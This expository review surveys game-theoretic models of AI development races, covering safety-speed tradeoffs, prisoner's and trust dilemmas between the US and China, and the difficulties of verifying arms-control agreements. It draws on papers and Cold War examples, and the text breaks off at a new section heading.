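Each team's capability in the model is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, almost any team can win by skipping precautions, but when µ is high, teams differ so widely in ability that a weaker team can seldom catch up this way. Risk always falls as µ rises, and when µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, because it depends on the technology, though funders could favour technical approaches in which haste brings little advantage.

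The effect of the number of teams is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/µ. With *n* teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, whereas five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

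Extra teams also increase the danger when all capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. This exception has little practical importance because it applies only where skill matters a great deal and the risk is already small. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a model of firms and also conclude that more competitors are worse. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of those resources on speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if AGI arrives.

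Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns what teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.25, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 0% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% | 73% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the race. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader becomes reckless whenever the second team is close behind. As skill matters more, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, so openness eventually becomes more dangerous than secrecy.

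There is some reason to doubt the 73% figure. With µ at 0.5, the formula for secret capabilities gives a risk of about two-thirds even as enmity approaches zero, although teams that do not care who wins have no reason to hurry. This happens because the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption, and in their version states that barely care who wins take full precautions.

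### When should rivals know how close they are?

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the advantage depends on a number called decisiveness, *m*. A state whose score is 0.2 above its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because states have more reason to give up safety for speed when speed does more to improve their chance of winning.

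Making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners drastically if they discover they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while a field is new and nobody knows what will work, and high near the end of the race. They conclude that openness helps in the early stages and does harm in the last ones. This advice is hard to apply because governments can't tell which stage they are in, and a government that wrongly thinks the end is near will cut corners needlessly.

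Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup. But disclosure can also start a race. The launch of the first satellite, *Sputnik*, also in 1957, publicly revealed a small gap, and the space race followed. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and no rival raced against it.

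The cases fit the model loosely. The main danger of the missile race was war, whereas the model is about accidents in development. American scientists began concealing their work on nuclear fission around 1940, which the paper attributes to the growing prospect of success. But the Second World War had just begun, so enmity was rising at the same time.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of fear overriding caution. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of the physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken less risk if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. That is plausible, but the Americans went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered, so hostility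 toward a rival may not be what keeps a dangerous project going, even if it is why the project started.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for example because both sides run dangerous experiments along the way. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less cautious. If such a race is also decisive, the risk can peak while enmity is still low. This version probably fits AI better than the original, since a state slightly behind may still have a system capable of escaping its control.

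### Why better safety techniques can backfire

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that making precautions cheaper or more effective can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. A state that does not yet fully understand the technology can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. Once a state fully understands the technology, it can use it with no risk.

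Stafford and colleagues consider a case where one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version of its AI carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state deploys it. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states will deploy their most powerful versions if it catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy them at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, because both states would stop waiting and deploy their most powerful versions throughout.

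Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It stops once states are deploying their most powerful systems at every stage, and further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they were already willing to gamble. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful between enemies than between moderately hostile states, although less hostility never makes the race more dangerous.

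Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they have a large one, or concentrate on making the weaker version of a technology safer. This advice does not apply to all AI research, because it assumes that states are holding back their strongest systems for fear of an accident. If states are already deploying those systems, a safety improvement would not remove any restraint, and delaying it would only prolong the danger.

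In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, because the laggard then waits. But a very hostile laggard whose technology gives it a real chance will gamble on that technology before understanding it, even though catching up would let it get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Whether a large lead permits caution therefore depends on what the state behind will do in the meantime.

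### Do people race like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race for money and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The players were strangers recruited online and matched in pairs, and each ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more points immediately (2.4 or 2, against 1 or 0.6). The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or half of that in a tie. It might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

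Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

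The best predictor they found of whether someone would choose Unsafe was the rival's last move. In their fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being further ahead made people more careful if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. For someone who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made them slightly less careful. All these findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers turned to after their predictions failed.

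The experiment also did not vary the enmity between players. Every pair competed under the same rules, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that one competitor's recklessness makes others more reckless, which is how Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams moving towards the equilibrium, but it provides no evidence on whether hostile rivals become more reckless than friendly ones.

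Language models are poor substitutes for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some could output the rules but failed to track the race, and presenting the game differently changed the models' choices even when the rules stayed the same.

### What the models leave out

None of the three race models allows states to make a binding agreement, but a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to a race. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate.

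The models do not let states attack each other, so a losing state can cut corners on safety or accept defeat, but it cannot sabotage its rival's laboratories or threaten war. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that rivals may attack to stop a dangerous shift in power, but set this aside to concentrate on accidents. How this omission biases the results is unclear, because the threat of a preventive attack might persuade the leading state to slow down, or might make it hide its work and hurry. The models also leave out espionage, which probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. And they make every state race, although most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

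The most serious omission from Stafford and colleagues' model may be that states do not learn about the danger itself. They learn how to use the technology more safely, but they know from the start how risky each choice is. Real governments do not know this, and in ordinary investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. But Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, and explains this as a contest in which each fears that the other will move first.

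Enmity would also change if a government discovered that the danger was greater than expected. Armstrong and colleagues set a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how much worse than its own success a team considers a rival's victory, as a share of how much worse it considers a disaster. Suppose a government rates its own success at 10, its rival's safe success at 5 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 5/10, or 0.5. If a serious accident convinces it that a disaster would be more like −90, its enmity falls to 5/100, or 0.05, even though its opinion of its rival hasn't changed. If both governments changed their minds in this way, the leader in the worked example, where the lead was 0.2, would raise its safety level from 0.4 to 1. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has a separate variable for how bad losing control would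 be for the two states.

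## When is mutual restraint in each rival's own interest?

Two hostile states may both race to develop AI even though each would prefer that neither did. Whether diplomacy can help depends on what each would do if it were certain that the other was holding back. A state that would race anyway gains nothing from proof that its rival is keeping a promise. If both would hold back, each only has to convince the other that it is doing so.

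Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by defecting, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The second is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

### Two games that differ by one number

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, its benefit from adopting AGI later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50%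 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers, when AGI arrives.

Suppose *A* is 12, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Two careful countries can each expect 7. A country that accelerates alone can expect 10 − *c*, its careful rival 4 − *c*, and two that both accelerate 7 − *c* each. If *c* is 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (the first country's payoff comes first):

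| | Second country is careful | Second country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **First country accelerates** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Whatever its rival does, each country gains by accelerating, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 7. If *c* rises to 4, the same model gives a trust dilemma:

| | Second country is careful | Second country accelerates |
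|---|---|---|
| **First country is careful** | 7, 7 | 0, 6 |
| **First country accelerates** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A country with a careful rival now prefers to be careful. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because 3 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which one the countries get depends on what each expects the other to do.

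In general, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the product, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. In the example the product is 3.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing cheats or by sharing the benefits of AGI so that *B* comes closer to *A*. In a trust dilemma, a treaty only has to make each side confident enough that the other will be careful. In the model, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival is careful is at least (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 75% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 30. Some trust dilemmas are therefore almost as hard for diplomats as a prisoner's dilemma. Hostility makes restraint harder in either game, because a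 country that fears its rival's victory sees a larger gap between *A* and *B*. It then needs more confidence to hold back, and beyond a certain point even certainty that its rival will be careful is not enough.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *c*. People who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma usually argue that the prize is too large, or defeat too terrible, for any state to hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them before disagreeing. One is Aschenbrenner, who thinks an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because a party could too easily race ahead to superintelligence. The other is Hunter Ash, a commentator who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can build bombs without using them, and retaliate if attacked. With AGI, Ash argues, building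 the system and firing it are the same act, so a state that held back could not retaliate. He thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

Ash describes how bad it would be to hold back while a rival cheats. That is also the worst outcome in a trust dilemma, so it can't show which game the states are in. He also needs to show that a state would build the system even if it were sure nobody else was.

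*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger whereas misaligned AI is a prospective one. Under this assumption, a country that pauses always becomes less secure. Some officials may well think this way. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so a country that followed it would keep racing however dangerous the technology became.

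Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

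Repetition makes things worse, which is a little surprising because game theorists usually expect it to help, since a country that cheats today can suffer for it tomorrow. But whoever builds AGI ends the game, so Abraham and colleagues also model a series of rounds in any of which AGI might arrive. Suppose we use the first table again, with *c* at 1, and each round without AGI gives the countries 1 each if both are careful, 0 each if both accelerate, and 2 to a country that accelerates alone. Each country threatens to accelerate forever if the other cheats. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, this threat keeps both countries careful if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%. An agreement that works while AGI is far off may therefore collapse as AGI gets near, when the countries most need it.

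### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premises of people who want to race and argues that those premises support restraint. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what ASI could do and care most about survival. They argue that three dangers follow.

The first is war. If an American ASI could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, none of them attractive. China might not have noticed that ASI matters, in which case there is no race to win. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would probably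 be too large. Or China might expect to win, which would mean the race was so close that neither side had time for caution. Better security would protect the American lead from theft, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the first assumption makes it both worse and more likely. A system with a decisive advantage could defeat its owner too. And to get that far ahead, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

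The third, which Mateusz also describes, is the threat to the winner's own democracy. The company, project leader or government agency that controlled ASI would have as great an advantage over Congress and the courts as over China. If it had built the system quickly and in secret, nobody outside would have had a chance to set limits on it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built ASI, but they also show why a state might build one anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it should build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would make holding back safer for the United States if it cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10%, for example to 5%.

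The argument is strongest for a state that wants only to survive. Such a state gains nothing from building AGI first if no rival is trying to build it, so even a modest danger is enough to deter it. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model differ because they want to be first for its own sake, and because one of them gets AGI even when both are careful. Much of the disagreement about which game states are playing comes from these differences. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the wish to avoid an adversary's dominance supports an agreement as much as it supports a race.

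However, restraint today doesn't guarantee restraint in ten years. A state that expects an agreement to eventually fail has to compare the risk of building ASI now with the risk that the agreement collapses later. Katzke and Futerman say little about the risk of a later collapse.

They do argue that states could accept imperfect verification (checks that the other side is complying). In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 2 if it defects alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. (The printed table swaps the last two values, which is wrong for a trust dilemma.) A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That low threshold is encouraging, but it depends on the chosen payoffs. If defecting alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 50% sure.

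Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states might need only to show each other that they are rational. That can't be enough, since two rational countries both accelerate in the first table above. Each must also believe that the other sees the same dangers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the argument, makes the more practical recommendation that American and Chinese officials and technical experts start by working out a shared understanding of what ASI could do.

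### How dangerous would ASI have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how high the risk of doom must be for mutual restraint to be in each state's interest. If neither state builds ASI, both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds it, there is a probability *q* of doom for both, and otherwise the builder wins. A state whose rival has paused should therefore pause too if *q* times the badness of doom exceeds (1 − *q*) times the value of winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, any risk above 1% is enough. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

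This calculation does not include how bad it would be to lose, since a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. The post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But such fear still makes agreement harder, because a state needs to be more confident that its rival will pause. Two bitter enemies can therefore both prefer an agreement but be unable to trust it. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the risk of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a state should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If it thinks losing would be as bad as doom, it needs to be at least 80% sure.

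One LessWrong reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thought winning might be worth much more than the post assumed. A leader could hope that ASI would cure ageing, so winning quickly might mean not dying. The author doubted that politicians were considering this. The reader replied that they would start to at about the same time as they began to take extinction seriously. If so, as leaders learn more about ASI, they may see both a larger prize and a greater danger, and the ratio between the two might not change much.

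The temptation to cheat also depends on how likely cheating is to work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes using specially designed hardware to check compliance, estimates that if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, an agreement is stable unless a party thinks cheating would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning. Few governments would be that confident if they expected their rival to find out quickly and respond.

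### A model with unequal rivals

Roussel and colleagues model two states, possibly of different strength, that each either race or pause. If the first state to build ASI raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of it. If it paused, there is no such risk. A safe win, in which the winner keeps control, is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how hostile the states are and how much the benefits spread. Loss of control costs both states *C*. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a disaster to be far worse than total defeat.

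The last two variables determine who wins. The capability gap, Δ, is the stronger state's lead, and uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the race is. If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which falls to 50% when Δ is zero. A state that races while its rival pauses gets an extra 0.15 of capability. When σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 82%.

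For equal rivals, the payoffs to one state are as follows:

| What the two states do | *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | *W* = 0.7, *C* = 1 | *W* = 1, *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| **It races and its rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| **It pauses and its rival races** | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.06 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The other two are trust dilemmas, in which a mutual pause is stable. In the second column, lower stakes make the pause stable without any greater fear of disaster. In the third, the stakes are as high as in the first, but the pause is stable because the states fear disaster more.

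The model has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a state pauses if its rival pauses:

*C* = (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races:

*C* = (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For equal rivals *L* is 0.5, which gives these figures:

| Equal rivals | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
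|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, σ = 0.1** | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| ***W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | *C* above 0.81 | *C* above 5.91 |
| ***W* = 1, σ = 0.2** | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome below the lower threshold Preemption, where both states race, and the outcome above the higher one Safe Harmony, where both pause. They call the range in between Trust, where either outcome is stable. The confidence a state needs there before it pauses varies widely. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, it must be about 79% sure that its rival will pause when *C* is 2, but only about 20% sure when *C* is 5. Katzke and Futerman's tolerance for poor verification is therefore reasonable if governments are very frightened of ASI, but much less so if they are only slightly more frightened than a stable mutual pause requires.

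Unequal rivals can also end up in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, so it has little to gain from racing, and it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above 1.35. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause but 38% if it races alone, so it joins the leader in pausing only once *C* is above 3.56. Subversion occurs between these two values of *C*, where the leader's pause gives the laggard an opportunity to race alone.

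Above 3.56, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. This requires no trust, because the leader pauses regardless and the laggard then prefers to pause too. With a clear lead, mutual restraint therefore requires more fear of ASI but less trust between the states. The leader can also lower the laggard's threshold by making defeat less harmful. If it shares enough of the benefits to bring *W* down to 0.7, the threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19. Reassurance alone would achieve little in Subversion, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause and races for that reason.

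### How reliable are these numbers?

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which median estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. In an earlier survey, the total estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. But the surveyed researchers were not estimating how much danger a race would add, which is the input the model requires.

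The thresholds depend heavily on the level of risk chosen. For equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a risk of 5% would move the two thresholds to about 2.9 and 5.2, and a risk of 30% would move them to about 0.6 and 21. In the model, a more dangerous race makes a state less willing to pause alone, which seems odd. This happens because the model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one. In reality, a reckless shortcut might save very little time.

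In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty parameter σ measures how much luck affects who wins, although they describe it as doubt about whether ASI is possible. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them builds ASI whatever σ is. When luck matters more, being faster helps less, so states have less reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues found much the same when they varied how decisive a race was.

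The model also assumes that the two governments agree on *C*. Suppose they are equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, and one thinks *C* is 3 while the other thinks it is 1. The second will race whatever its rival does. The first would pause if its rival did, but 3 is well below the 8.86 it would need to pause alone, so the less worried government's decision to race leads it to race too. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks in the same way, and they acknowledge that real countries may not.

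Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, an American executive order on AI safety in 2023, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government would give up a lead because of it, and American polls don't measure opinion in Beijing.

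The word "pause" may be the model's most misleading feature. When both states pause, one of them still builds ASI, though safely, and at *W* = 1 the other still loses everything, so the pause is really a careful race. By contrast, the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with which Roussel and colleagues begin their paper, calls for a prohibition on building ASI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

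A real moratorium could be harder to keep than the model's pause, because a state that cheated would have no competitor. If equal rivals valued the moratorium at 0.5, the same as the model's pause when *W* is 1, a cheat that was certain to finish first would get 0.85 − 0.15*C*. *C* would then have to be above 2.33 to deter cheating, instead of 1.59. But a moratorium could also be easier to keep, because a government that cares mainly about survival might value it at more than 0.5, since the model's pause gives it only an even chance of keeping its independence. If it valued the moratorium at 0.7, any *C* above 1 would be enough.

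### How long does the interest last?

The states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose once, but real states can change course at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate regardless of what they do. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

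When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and lasting restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Roussel and colleagues' equal rivals go through the same sequence as *C* rises, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the details of either model. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader races to a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits, while the follower races until it has caught up. Faster safety research and greater patience among firms favour restraint. But two firms that expect each other to race may still do so, even if safety research progresses almost as fast as AI itself. Restraint is also harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, since it can build up a lead before its rival responds.

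In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower, and argues that a mutual pause may be in both countries' interest only for a while. A leader that pauses alone does not lose its lead immediately, because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's main example, which is an invented scenario and not a forecast, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep acquiring computers during a pause, so a country that cheated in the second year could advance faster than one that cheated in the first, and its rival would have less time to react. The countries in this scenario can sustain a mutual pause for about 19 months, or about 25 if both carry out safety research that the other can verify.

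## Why is it hard for rivals to check that an agreement is kept?

Verification is the obvious way for states in a trust dilemma to gain confidence in each other, but rivals have seldom agreed to anything as open as letting each other see inside their laboratories. Scholars give three main reasons: states can't bind themselves to keep a promise once breaking it benefits them, inspections thorough enough to expose cheating also expose secrets, and a government may turn down a bargain that helps it because the bargain helps its rival more.

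### Promises that nobody can enforce

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight. War destroys wealth on both sides, so there should normally be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they miss it, he argued, is that each government knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a motive to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem, which is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise once breaking it becomes profitable.

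Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 100 over the long run. A war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning, so either can expect 40 from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 45 to the first state and 55 to the second. But suppose the second state is growing, and will have an 80% chance of winning a war next year. It could then expect 70 from fighting, so it would refuse to leave the first state more than 30. It can promise today to accept 55, and may mean it, but nobody could enforce the promise. The first state therefore fights now for 40 instead of waiting for 30, and both end up worse off than under the peaceful split.

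An arms agreement faces the same difficulty if a breach would change the balance of power. This is usually manageable. A country that secretly builds 50 missiles too many gains little before its rival finds out, and the rival can then build 50 of its own. But if the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state that cheated successfully would not have to fear retaliation. Any penalty would have to come before the cheating succeeded, so the agreement would depend almost entirely on early warning.

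### Why states keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state that is keeping an agreement can prove it by giving the other side enough access to its territory. Rivals therefore ought to be able to get early warning of cheating. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 unless we also know why states don't allow that access.

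Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that might respond by going to war or arming too. In a simplified version, suppose a secret attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next round. Success would be worth 60 more than being punished, so the attempt is worth 5 (10% of 60, minus 1). Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the would-be cheat, which loses that 10 if the attempt succeeds, because its new weapons reveal the breach, or if monitors catch it first. For the expected loss to reach 5, monitors must catch at least 44% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 80, they would have to catch 67%.

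An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of transparency. The minimum rises when a state can arm quickly, when the new weapon would matter more, and when military work looks like civilian work. All three conditions would probably hold for ASI.

There is also a maximum amount that inspectors can be allowed to learn. Inspectors who come to look for one weapon may see others, or learn how to attack the base they are visiting. If they learn too much, their government will gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise not to use it. An agreement is possible only if the minimum that inspectors must learn to detect cheating is below this maximum. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

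If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, then in the model an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The watching state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm. With AI, though, a government that had disbanded its own research teams to comply would respond more slowly than one that had never signed. A government would therefore want to keep enough of its project intact to restart quickly, and its rival might object to that.

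Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even when there was nothing to find. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened without this trade-off between openness and security. It is hard to be sure, since the United States had other quarrels with Saddam,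 but the officials' misreading of his refusals is well documented.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners, for example, could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to accept them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspections might have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was hollow. Britain wanted to hide its weakness, and Saddam was in a similar position.

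The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This makes them important cases, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending.

### Who gains more

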